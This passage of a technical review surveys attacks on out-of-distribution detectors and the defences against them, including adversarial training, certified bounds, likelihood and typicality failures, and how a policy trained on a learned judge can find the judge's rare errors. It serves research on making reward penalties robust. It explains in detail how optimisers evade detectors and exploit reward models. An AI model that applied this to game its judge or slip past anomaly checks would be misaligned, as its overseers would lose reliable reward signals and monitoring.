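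The second was resolution. CIFAR images are 32×32 pixels, and Fort enlarged them to 384×384 for the network. In the main attack, the optimiser could change every pixel of the enlarged image, and the AUROC fell to 0.41 for the Mahalanobis detector and 0.72 for the relative version. When the optimiser could change only the original small image, the AUROCs fell to 0.93 and 0.90. The linear example suggests such a difference, since an image with 1/144 as many values allows a shift 1/12 as large. The comparison used only 32 attacked images.

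Low resolution protects a detector only if the attacker has to submit small images and can make only very small changes. At a limit of 8/255, the linear example gives a shift of about seven standard deviations even for a 32×32 image. The detectors that Chen and colleagues tested also failed on CIFAR images at 1/255, although the attacker in that test could alter the ordinary images as well.

### A larger limit, and both sides attacked

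Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) argued in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* that earlier studies had used limits that were too small or attacks that were too weak. They raised the limit to 8/255. The table gives the AUROC of an undefended vision transformer with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary images, averaged over eight collections of outliers.

| Anomaly score | No attack | Ordinary images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
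|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.951 | 0.427 | 0.446 | 0.025 |

When the attack altered both the ordinary images and the outliers, the Mahalanobis detector scored practically every ordinary image as stranger than every outlier. Attacking both sets in effect doubles the attacker's allowance. Suppose ordinary images score 1 and outliers score 5, and an attack can move any score by 3. Attacking only the outliers lowers their score to 2, which is still above 1. Attacking both sets also raises the ordinary images to 4, so the order reverses.

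For a distributional penalty, the column for attacked outliers matters most, because making the reference data look strange does not help an optimiser. In that column, the Mahalanobis distance scores 0.495, which is no better than guessing but a much less severe failure than a score of zero.

The 0.495 is higher than Fort's 0.41, even though the attacker could change each pixel eight times as much as in Fort's study. The two studies used different outliers and ordinary images, and the attack by Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran for 10 steps while Fort's ran for 30. A longer attack might have lowered the 0.495 further. Chen and colleagues point out that an attack gives only a lower limit on a detector's worst-case error, since a better attack may cause more errors.

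### Attacking the classifier instead of the detector

Some studies had reported much better results because they altered images to fool the classifier rather than the detector, then checked whether the detector still worked. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried both kinds of attack on a detector trained to resist attacks. Its AUROC was 0.813 when they altered ordinary images to fool the classifier and 0.544 when they altered them to fool the detector.

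Attacks on the classifier and attacks on the detector follow different gradients. An attack on the classifier might turn a confident "cat" into a confident "dog". The maximum softmax probability stays as high as before, so the anomaly score hardly changes. An attack on the detector would instead push the image towards a point where the classifier is unsure of every label.

The first kind of attack also shows that an OOD detector may flag few of the images that a classifier gets wrong. Chen and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images by 1/255 to fool the classifier, without trying to evade the detectors. At thresholds that flagged 5% of unaltered images, the Mahalanobis detector flagged 7% of the altered ones and the maximum softmax detector 11%. On CIFAR-100, the softmax detector flagged fewer than 0.1%. Chen and colleagues regard this as correct behaviour, because a slightly altered photograph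 of a cat still belongs with the other cats. But a developer relying on the detector to catch the classifier's mistakes would have got almost no warning.

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give adaptive attacks. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, distinguish attacks on the classifier from attacks on the detector and test 16 detectors against the first kind. They put defence against adaptive attacks at the last level of their proposed roadmap, but do not consider it the ultimate goal for OOD detectors. That position is reasonable for a detector meant to catch inputs that are unusual by accident, such as a new kind of object in front of a camera, but much harder to defend when the detector's score is part of a training objective that rewards the optimiser for lowering it.

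### Newer detectors

Detectors have improved since 2022, but mainly on unaltered images. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) attacked several recent detectors. The energy score uses the classifier's raw scores instead of its probabilities, and GEN measures how widely the probabilities are spread. fDBD estimates how close an image lies to the boundary between two classes. PRO first alters the image to reduce the classifier's confidence, which is thought to fall more easily for outliers, and then applies another score. The table gives the AUROC when CIFAR-10 supplies the ordinary images and only the outliers are attacked.

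| Detector | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Energy (2020) | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| GEN (2023) | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| fDBD (2024) | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| PRO with fDBD (2025) | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

The energy score and GEN did no better than the maximum softmax probability, which dates from 2017. fDBD and PRO did better at every limit, but their AUROCs were both already below 0.5 at 4/255. PRO's figures may be too high, since the attack appears to have followed the gradient of the underlying fDBD score without allowing for PRO's extra step. With CIFAR-100 as the source of ordinary images, adding PRO to fDBD lowered the AUROC at 4/255 from 0.30 to 0.28.

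A detector described in *RODEO* (2025) had an AUROC of zero under a 1,000-step attack unless its developers trained it on attacked images. Stoica and colleagues propose a defence that scores 25 noisy copies of each image and favours images whose scores are stable. Combined with fDBD, it had an AUROC of 0.87 without an attack and 0.59 under attack at 8/255.

### Does the attacker need the gradient?

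Nearly all of these attacks used the detector's gradient. They show that an image that fools the detector exists very close to almost any outlier. They provide less evidence about how quickly an optimiser could find such an image if it received only a score for each attempt, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Carlini and Wagner tested an intermediate case where the attacker knew the type of detector but not its parameters. The attacker trained a similar detector on different data, attacked that one, and used the resulting images on the real one. Against a classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples, the attack succeeded 98% of the time, with only 4% more distortion than the same kind of attack needed on an undefended classifier. Against a detector that read a network's internal layers, it succeeded 84% of the time, or 98% when the attacker accepted 28% more distortion. Hiding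 a detector's parameters therefore gave little protection against an attacker who could train a similar one.

Stoica and colleagues had a different result with black-box attacks on their own noise-based detector. Within the usual limit of 8/255, these attacks could not reliably lower its performance, and successful attacks needed much larger changes to the image. That detector was the most robust in their study, so the result may not hold for the others.

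## Can a detector be trained or proved to resist attack?

Most of the image detectors that failed under attack had been trained only on unaltered pictures. One defence is to attack the detector throughout training and teach it the right answer for each altered picture. Another is to prove that no small change to a particular outlier can make the detector classify it as ordinary.

### Training on attacked images

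Adversarial training repeats two steps. An attack searches for the small change to each training image that causes the largest error, and the training algorithm then adjusts the network to reduce that error. Chen and colleagues applied this to OOD detection in a method they named ALOE, which chooses the network's parameters to minimise

E_in[ max_δ −log p_y(x + δ) ] + c·E_out[ max_δ −(1/K)·Σ log p_k(x + δ) ]

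E_in is the average over the ordinary images, and E_out is the average over a set of training outliers. The change δ can alter each pixel value by at most ε. There are K classes, the network assigns probability p_k to class k, and y is the correct class. The constant c is the weight of the second term.

The first term is large when the network no longer classifies an altered image of a cat as a cat. The second is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. The attack therefore alters each outlier to make the network favour one class more strongly, and training moves the probabilities back towards equal.

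Nobody can calculate the two maxima exactly, so the attack approximates them with a few gradient steps.

ALOE's AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary images fell only from 0.983 to 0.913 when both ordinary images and outliers were altered by 1/255, whereas outlier exposure's had fallen to 0.25. A version of ALOE trained with attacks on only the ordinary images reached 0.784, so attacking the outliers as well helped considerably.

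ALOE was still a weak filter against attacks. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, it accepted 54% of attacked outliers, compared with 5% of unaltered outliers.

### Larger changes

Azizmalayeri and colleagues retrained ALOE with a limit of 8/255 and attacked it at the same limit. They also proposed a detector, ATD (adversarially trained discriminator). The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary images, averaged over eight sets of outliers.

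| Detector | No attack | Ordinary images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

When the attack altered both the in-distribution inputs and the outliers, ALOE did worse than guessing. When it altered only the outliers, the case that matters for a distributional penalty, ALOE did slightly better than guessing and ATD still ranked most outliers correctly.

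ATD has three parts. A network that has already been adversarially trained extracts features from each image, a generator produces features of synthetic outliers, and a discriminator learns to tell ordinary features from outlying ones. ATD includes the generator because any real dataset contains only a few of the outliers a detector might meet. During training, the attack alters the ordinary images and the real outliers but not the synthetic ones, because the generator already produces those to fool the discriminator.

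Most of the robustness came from the robust feature network. Replacing it with an ordinary one lowered the AUROC on attacked outliers from 0.862 to 0.147. Keeping it but training the discriminator without attacks lowered the AUROC to 0.720.

In gradient masking, a detector survives an attack because its gradient is misleading, even though some change to the input would fool it. To check for this, Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked ATD with images built to fool seven other detectors, and none of these worked as well as attacking ATD directly. AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, lowered the AUROC on outliers only to 0.861. *HALO* (2025), which describes a later robust detector, reports similar checks, including an attack that uses no gradients.

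An attack tailored to a specific detector can still reduce its performance more than a standard attack does. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes a detector that shifts each image at random before scoring it. An attack that averaged its gradient over many such shifts usually lowered performance by 5 to 10 points more than a standard attack. At a perturbation size of 8/255, it reduced AUROC to 0.671, 0.625 and 0.554 on three collections of industrial photographs.

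### Choosing the training outliers

*RODEO* argues that the training outliers should be varied and close to the ordinary data. A simplified version of its mathematical example shows why closeness matters. Suppose ordinary inputs and outliers are numbers, each group spread around its own centre with a standard deviation of 1. The test outliers are centred 4 units from the centre of the ordinary inputs, and an attacker can move any input by 0.5. The detector draws its boundary halfway between the ordinary centre and the centre of the training outliers.

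| Distance to training outliers | Attacked ordinary inputs rejected | Attacked test outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 7% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 31% |
| 8 | 0.02% | 69% |

If the training outliers are far from the ordinary data, the detector sets its boundary too far out and classifies nearer outliers as ordinary. The training outliers also need to be varied. If they all lie to the right of the ordinary data, the detector learns nothing about outliers on the left.

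RODEO therefore creates outliers by using an image generator to alter each ordinary image towards a related but different description, such as a broken screw instead of a screw. When one handwritten digit was the ordinary class and the other digits were outliers, training on miscellaneous photographs gave an AUROC of 0.428 under attack, while training on the generated outliers gave 0.946. On CIFAR-10, where miscellaneous photographs already resemble the ordinary images, the corresponding figures were 0.693 and 0.702.

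To protect a learned judge this way, a developer would need many bad outputs that closely resemble good ones, and would need to know they were bad.

### A detector that settles back

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, report the largest gain. Their detector also starts with an adversarially trained feature network. It then treats the features z as the starting position of a moving system:

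dz/dt = h(z)

The network learns the rule h. A point where h(z) = 0 is an equilibrium, because a system that starts there stays there. The equilibrium is stable if the system returns to it after a small push. For example, under the rule dz/dt = −2(z − z*), the distance from the equilibrium z* shrinks by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, in five units of time. The distance would grow by the same factor if the −2 were +2. If ordinary images and outliers settle at separate stable points, the system should cancel the effect of a small attack before the detector gives its score.

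Lyapunov stability theory gives a condition on h that makes an equilibrium stable. Mirzaei and Mathis add terms to the training loss that reward the network for meeting this condition. This encourages stability on the training data but does not prove it for a new image. The theory also does not cover the feature network that comes first, which might turn a small change in pixels into a large change in features.

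Their experiments suggest that the detector needs both the stability terms and adversarial training of the feature network. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary images, CIFAR-100 as the outliers and both attacked at 8/255, the full detector had an AUROC of 0.801. This fell to 0.176 without the stability terms and to 0.567 without the adversarial training.

This task is much harder than the one Azizmalayeri and colleagues used, which included some outliers that look nothing like CIFAR-10, such as handwritten digits. The next table separates the two tasks. Each cell gives the AUROC without an attack, then with both sets attacked at 8/255.

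| Detector | Mixed outliers | CIFAR-100 outliers |
|---|---|---|
| ALOE | 0.843 → 0.287 | 0.788 → 0.161 |
| ATD | 0.943 → 0.693 | 0.820 → 0.371 |
| RODEO | 0.932 → 0.695 | 0.756 → 0.378 |
| Lyapunov-based | Not reported | 0.882 → 0.801 |

RODEO barely improved on ATD on mixed outliers, although it raised the AUROC under attack from 0.548 to 0.647 when the ordinary images came from CIFAR-100. Comparing ATD's 0.693 with the Lyapunov-based detector's 0.801 would greatly understate the latter's gain on the same task. However, RODEO scored higher than the Lyapunov-based detector, 0.851 to 0.824, when the outliers were photographs of scenes from the LSUN collection.

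Results may not be comparable even when the task and the limit match. For ALOE on mixed outliers at a limit of 8/255, *RODEO* gives 0.978 without an attack and 0.050 with one, far from Azizmalayeri and colleagues' figures. Differences in how the two teams trained ALOE may explain the gap.

The three newer detectors also come from overlapping groups of researchers, who tested their own methods. The Lyapunov-based detector held up against AutoAttack (0.789) and a stronger adaptive version of it (0.764). But a system that damps small changes also weakens the gradients that many attacks follow, so it would be valuable for outside researchers to test the detector with an attack designed for it. Both scores come from attacks that altered normal inputs as well as outliers, and the detector should do at least as well when an attacker can alter only the outliers.

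### A ceiling on confidence

Even if one attack fails, a better one might succeed. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) proved limits that hold for every attack that changes an image by at most a given amount, ε. Their detector uses the classifier's confidence, measured as its maximum softmax probability, so they calculated an upper bound on that confidence for all images within ε of a given outlier.

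The method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of values that each pixel could take and works out the range of every later number in the network. Suppose one unit of the network calculates

z = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

If x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, then x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. The largest possible z is 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0, and the smallest is 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4. The next layer takes this range as its input, and the process repeats through the last layer.

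The last step gives D_kl, the most by which the raw score of class k could exceed that of class l. The classifier's confidence then satisfies

confidence ≤ max_k [ 1 / Σ_l exp(−D_kl) ]

If no score can exceed another by more than 0.97, a ten-class classifier's confidence in any class is at most 1/(1 + 9e^(−0.97)), or about 22.7%. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved a limit of this size for their CIFAR-10 classifier on a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the dataset's classes. The limit holds for any change of up to 0.01 per pixel value, about 2.5/255. A completely uncertain classifier would give each class 10%.

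The ceiling is often higher than any real attack could reach. If two numbers in a network always rise and fall by the same amount, their difference never changes, but the calculation allows for one rising while the other falls. These overestimates build up from layer to layer, and for a normally trained network the ceiling is too high to be useful. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained their network to lower the ceiling on a large collection of miscellaneous images.

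### What the guarantee costs

Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the result by comparing the actual confidence on each ordinary image with the ceiling for each outlier. This gives a guaranteed AUROC, which no attack on those outliers can lower if it stays within the limit. The table uses CIFAR-10 for the ordinary images, CIFAR-100 for the outliers and a limit of 0.01.

| Training method | No attack | Best attack found | Guaranteed |
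|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| Adversarial training on outliers | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0 |
| Ceiling lowered for 80% of training outliers | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| Ceiling lowered for all training outliers | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

The method with the strongest guarantee lowered AUROC on unaltered images by 0.224, and its guaranteed AUROC was only slightly better than guessing. Adversarial training did better in the other two columns. Its guaranteed figure of 0 means only that the calculation could not rule out an attack that defeats it completely. Its true worst case lies between 0 and 0.745, whereas the last method's lies between 0.542 and 0.547.

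Performance fell partly because the training outliers still included pictures of things in CIFAR-10's categories. Lowering confidence on those pictures also lowered it on ordinary ones. Exempting the hardest 20% of outliers in each training batch reversed much of the drop in performance.

Guarantees can be much better when the outliers are easy to recognise. With house numbers as the ordinary images and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the AUROC was 0.997 without an attack and the guaranteed AUROC was 0.981 at a limit of 0.03. With handwritten digits as the ordinary images and letters as the outliers, the AUROC was 0.990 without an attack, but the guaranteed AUROC was only 0.033 at a limit of 0.3. Azizmalayeri and colleagues judged that certified methods could not compete with adversarial training at 8/255, but the house-number result, at almost the same limit, suggests that this depends on the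 task.

The classifiers kept their ordinary accuracy. The two certified ones in the table labelled about 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, nearly the same as outlier exposure. An earlier method that certified the labels of ordinary images reached only 71% accuracy, at a slightly smaller limit.

### Outside the small region

Each certificate covers one outlier and its close neighbours. At a limit of 0.01, each pixel value can take only five of its 256 possible levels, so for a small colour image with 3,072 values, the certificate covers about one in 10⁵²⁵⁰ of all possible images. Most of the others are meaningless noise, but an optimiser that can produce any output can search among them.

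Such an optimiser can also choose its starting point, whereas a guaranteed AUROC summarises a fixed set of outliers, some with low ceilings and some with high ones. If a detector had a low ceiling for 99.9% of a million bad outputs, 1,000 would remain, and the optimiser would need only one that the judge also overrated.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports what happened when an attacker could make large changes. The attacker altered CIFAR-10 images heavily while still getting the desired label from a classifier. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, set to flag 5% of ordinary images, caught every one. The attacker then minimised

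classification loss + λ·a(x)

where a(x) is the Mahalanobis distance. This has the same structure as a reward with a distributional penalty. Even a very small λ reduced the detection rate from 100% to zero. The attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time for values of λ up to 0.02, and the changes to the images remained large.

The evasion also worked on an adversarially trained classifier. Its training to resist small changes had not protected it against large ones. The detector had no such training, so ATD or a certified detector might have done better.

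### Is detection easier than classification?

Researchers often turned to detection because rejecting altered images seemed easier than making a classifier robust enough to label them correctly. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the two tasks are closely linked.

Tramèr defines a detector as a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Tramèr shows how to turn any detector that is robust at distance ε into a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 and never rejects an input.

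Suppose the classifier receives an altered image x′ within ε/2 of x. If the detector gives x′ a label, the classifier uses it. If the detector rejects x′, the classifier searches within ε/2 of x′ for an image that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search must succeed, because x is within range and the detector accepts it. The label must also be correct, because any image in the search range is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the detector never gives a wrong label within that distance.

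Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 becomes a detector robust at ε if it rejects any image within ε/2 of another image that it labels differently. The detector also rejects the unaltered images on which the classifier was not robust.

Tramèr used the theorem to check the published claims for 14 detectors. One was claimed to handle 75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attacks of size 2.9 (the straight-line distance between the original and altered images). That would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, but the best known classifier reached only 30%. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a similar breakthrough, and most had been tested only against attacks that didn't take the detector into account. Later attacks broke many of them.

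The more recent *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) makes a much more modest claim. It reports that its detector, used alone and set to flag 5% of ordinary images, handled only 21% to 23% of images correctly under an adaptive attack.

The theorem allows a fast robust detector to exist without a fast robust classifier, because the classifier it describes has to search all the images near x′, which could take far too long to be practical. Tramèr replies that a shortage of data seems to limit today's classifiers more than a shortage of computation does, and the construction needs no extra data. If that is right, a detector that implies a far better classifier, even a slow one, deserves suspicion. This part of the argument rests on experience and could be wrong.

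The theorem concerns altered copies of ordinary images, which have a correct label. It also requires a measure of distance in which the direct route between two points is never longer than a route through a third. An outlier has no correct label, so the theorem sets no direct limit on detectors such as ATD. Consistent with this, Bitterwolf and colleagues certified low confidence on outliers without the loss of accuracy that came with certifying labels.

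The theorem could apply to a judge that sorts answers into good and bad, if distance is the number of changed words. If a detector caught every small edit that fooled the judge, there would also be a judge, perhaps a very slow one, that was robust to edits half as large. But the argument assumes that small edits don't change the correct verdict, and adding "not" can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

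## Why can an output look ordinary and still mislead the judge?

When a bad output gets both a low anomaly score and a high score from the judge, either the detector or the judge may be at fault. In a detector failure, the output is unlike the reference data but the detector scores it as ordinary, so a better detector would catch it. In a judge failure, the judge overrates an output that does resemble the reference data, so even a perfect detector would pass it.

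A clear, polite answer to a medical question can give the wrong dose. It looks like thousands of good answers, so an anomaly detector is unlikely to flag it. If the judge rewards clarity and politeness but can't check doses, the answer gets a high score.

There is some evidence that judges err less on ordinary material. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, modelled the internal features of image classifiers and found that errors tended to occur where those features were improbable. A distributional penalty should therefore remove some of a judge's errors, but not those it makes on ordinary outputs. LeVine and colleagues' reward model, for example, often disagreed with people on ordinary English summaries.

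### Which failure do the experiments show?

The attacks on image detectors mostly made the detectors fail. The outliers came from a different dataset than the reference images, so a picture of an aeroplane was still an outlier after an attacker had changed each pixel value by 1/255.

Researchers disagree about whether a slightly altered cat image that fools a classifier is ordinary. Chen and colleagues say it is, so they count the mistake as a failure of the judge, here the classifier. Karunanayake and colleagues instead treat adversarial changes as a shift away from the training data, like a change of style but smaller. On that view, a detector should flag the image.

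It is hard to tell whether a fluent jailbreak is out of distribution, because no dataset label marks it as such. The entropy trace in some fluent suffixes suggests that they were still unusual in a way that perplexity missed, which would make them detector failures. A role-play jailbreak written by a person may be no more unusual than other fiction, in which case the failure is in the model that complied.

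### When foreign images are more likely

A perplexity filter relies on a model giving familiar inputs higher probability than unfamiliar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this assumption on generative models that learn a probability density over whole images. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of an image's density divided by its number of pixel values. A lower figure means the model gives the image a higher density.

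| Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

Each of the two models assigned higher likelihood to images from a dataset it was not trained on. For CIFAR-10, the gap is 1.075 bits on each of 3,072 values, or about 3,300 bits per image. A penalty based on this likelihood would be larger for ordinary photographs than for house numbers, even though nobody had altered the house numbers to fool the model. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same error, and averaging the likelihoods of five models did not correct it.

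Nalisnick and colleagues trace much of the effect to variance. House numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them. Suppose a model expects each value to follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The average log-density it gives to data with mean 0 and variance v is

constant − v/2

Data with a variance of 0.25 therefore score 0.375 higher per value than data that fit the model exactly. In the experiments, making images greyer also raised their likelihood, and images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood.

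The models may also have learned the wrong things about images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that models of the type in the table learn how neighbouring pixels relate instead of what the image shows.

### Likely and typical

Likelihood can mislead even when the probabilities are exactly right. Take a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and toss it 100 times.

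| Result | Probability of one such sequence | Number of such sequences | Chance of getting any of them | Perplexity per toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 heads | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ | 1 | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ | 1.67 |
| 60 heads | 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 8.1% | 1.96 |
| 40 heads | 1.8 × 10⁻³³ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 0.002% | 2.13 |

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a run of 100 heads is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads. Yet the run will almost certainly never come up, because there is only one such sequence and there are about 10²⁸ with 60 heads. A filter that flags only high perplexity would treat 100 heads as the most ordinary result, because it has the lowest perplexity of any sequence.

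Information theory describes ordinary results with a typical set, which contains the sequences that satisfy

| −(1/n)·log p(x) − H | ≤ ε

Here n is the number of tosses, H is the coin's entropy (about 0.673 per toss) and ε is a small allowance. A long series of tosses almost always falls in this set, but a series of 100 heads does not.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) turned this condition into a test that flags inputs whose likelihood is either too high or too low. The test caught out-of-distribution images in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed. It is harder to apply to text because long texts from a language model need not converge to the same likelihood, as *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) explains. For example, a legal form and a poem could both be typical at very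 different perplexities.

The test still passes a sequence of 60 heads followed by 40 tails, because that sequence is exactly as likely as any other with 60 heads. A machine that printed only that sequence would never fail. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove a general version of this in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. Under mild conditions, any test that scores one input at a time does no better than guessing at detecting inputs from some out-of-distribution source, even if the test uses the true probabilities of the ordinary data.

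The sequence looks suspicious to a person because it's easy to imagine a machine that would print it. Bayes' rule expresses this comparison:

odds that x is foreign = [p(x | foreign source) / p(x | ordinary source)] × prior odds

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a likelihood score supplies only the denominator of the likelihood ratio. For the machine that always prints 60 heads and 40 tails, the ratio is about 10²⁹, which would outweigh almost any prior doubt. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that this ratio is the principled test. But to use it, a developer has to guess what foreign outputs will look like, and an optimiser may find ones that don't fit the guess.

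### Would a perfect model of the data help?

A more accurate model can be a worse detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, ordinary values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary values gives higher strangeness scores to values further from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives higher scores to larger values, and its AUROC is about 0.92. The wrong model detects better because the foreign values happen to lie on the right. Li and colleagues saw the same effect with the Mahalanobis distance on real images, where making the model of the ordinary features less accurate steadily improved detection.

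Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a different objection, which is that density depends on how somebody chooses to describe the data. Suppose a factory cuts square tiles with sides evenly spread between 0 and 2 metres. By side length, every tile is equally ordinary. If z = x² is the area of a tile with side x, its density is

p(z) = p(x) / 2x

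Measured by area, a tile with a 0.1-metre side has a density of 2.5 and a tile with a 1.9-metre side has a density of 0.13. The small tile's density is now 19 times as high, so it looks more ordinary, although the tiles have not changed. Le Lan and Dinh prove that data can be redescribed, without losing information, to produce almost any ranking by density. Typicality tests fail in the same way.

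Their proof covers continuous data and does not apply directly to text, since renaming tokens does not change their probabilities. But they note that dividing text into tokens is also an arbitrary choice. This choice affected Al-Lawati and colleagues' results, where switching from tokens to characters reversed which attack prompts had the lower perplexity.

Zhang and colleagues blame the models instead. They argue that the true source of CIFAR-10 images would never produce a house number, so a perfect model would give house numbers a probability of zero. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the two kinds of image are completely separate, because adding even slight random noise would make it possible for either source to produce any image. If Zhang and colleagues are right, better models could remove many detector failures.

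Better models would not remove judge failures, because a source that produces good medical answers can also produce an answer with the wrong dose. Zhang and colleagues prove that no test can perfectly separate two sources whose outputs overlap.

A detector may also miss the judge's failures if it uses the judge's own features. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs from its features. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of only 0.537, because training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. Similarly, if a reward model's features do not change when a dose is wrong, an anomaly score calculated from those features will not change either.

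### How soon does a search find a mistake?

Suppose a perfect detector removes every unfamiliar output, and the judge badly overrates only 1 in 10,000 of those that pass. If each draw has the same independent chance p of being such an error, the probability of finding at least one in k draws is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Draws | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

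If the error rate is about 1 in 10,000, a developer who checks 1,000 outputs will probably find no errors, but a search through 50,000 will almost certainly find at least one, and about five on average. To keep the chance of finding any error in 50,000 draws below 1%, the error rate would have to be below about 1 in 5 million.

The formula assumes that every draw has the same chance of being an error. In practice, some prompts are much more likely than others to expose a judge's mistakes. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study a similar problem, the risk that a deployed model produces a harmful output. They give each query i its own rate pᵢ, so the chance of at least one failure is

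1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose that for one prompt in a hundred, the judge errs on 1% of outputs, and that it never errs on the other prompts. Its average error rate is 1 in 10,000, but the chance that a search finds an error depends on how it divides its draws among randomly chosen prompts.

| How the search divides 50,000 draws | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| One draw on each of 50,000 prompts | 99.3% |
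| 1,000 draws on each of 50 prompts | 39.5% |
| All on one prompt | 1% |

Real success rates do vary this much. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. On each item, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average over all items usually fell much more slowly, because of a few very hard items.

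Draws may also resemble one another. If a policy's 50,000 replies came in groups of 100 near-copies, the search would have made only about 500 independent draws, with a 4.9% chance of finding an error.

### A search that learns from its scores

Uneven rates and repetition make a search slower than the simple formula predicts, but feedback makes it faster because an optimiser uses earlier scores to choose what to try next.

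*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared random sampling with guided search on small language models. The study chose output tokens that the models produced for between one in a billion and one in 100,000 random inputs. With a budget of 65,536 runs, random sampling would usually find none. Methods that steered the search towards promising inputs estimated the probabilities much better, and one of them used search steps from GCG. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) still treats random sampling as infeasible in this range.

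Wu and Hilton also give a formula that describes training with a KL penalty. If the penalty has weight τ, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty is

π(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/τ)

where π_ref is the reference policy. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the reference policy's outputs are errors, and that the judge scores them 5 points above all the others.

| Weight τ | Share of errors in the best policy's outputs |
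|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.25 | Over 99.9% |

With a weak enough KL penalty, a mistake that was very rare becomes the policy's usual output. If the mistakes look as ordinary as the correct outputs, deducting points for anomalies lowers the scores of both equally and leaves the shares in the table unchanged. The table describes the mathematical optimum, which a real training run may never reach.

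### Is a model in training like an attacker?

A model in training differs from a deliberate attacker in several ways.

| | Deliberate attacker | Model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | May follow those of the judge and detector | Usually receives only scores |
| Attempts | Can spend them all on one target | Spreads them over many prompts and learns from all of them |
| Freedom | Often limited to small image changes or an added suffix | Can write any text, but starts from its existing habits |
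| Judge | Usually fixed during the attack | Developer can retrain it |

Access to gradients is probably the largest difference. An attacker who has the judge's gradients can reach strings that nobody would write by chance. Reinforcement learning usually estimates a different gradient, that of the policy's own probabilities:

average of (r(x) − b) · ∇ log π(x)

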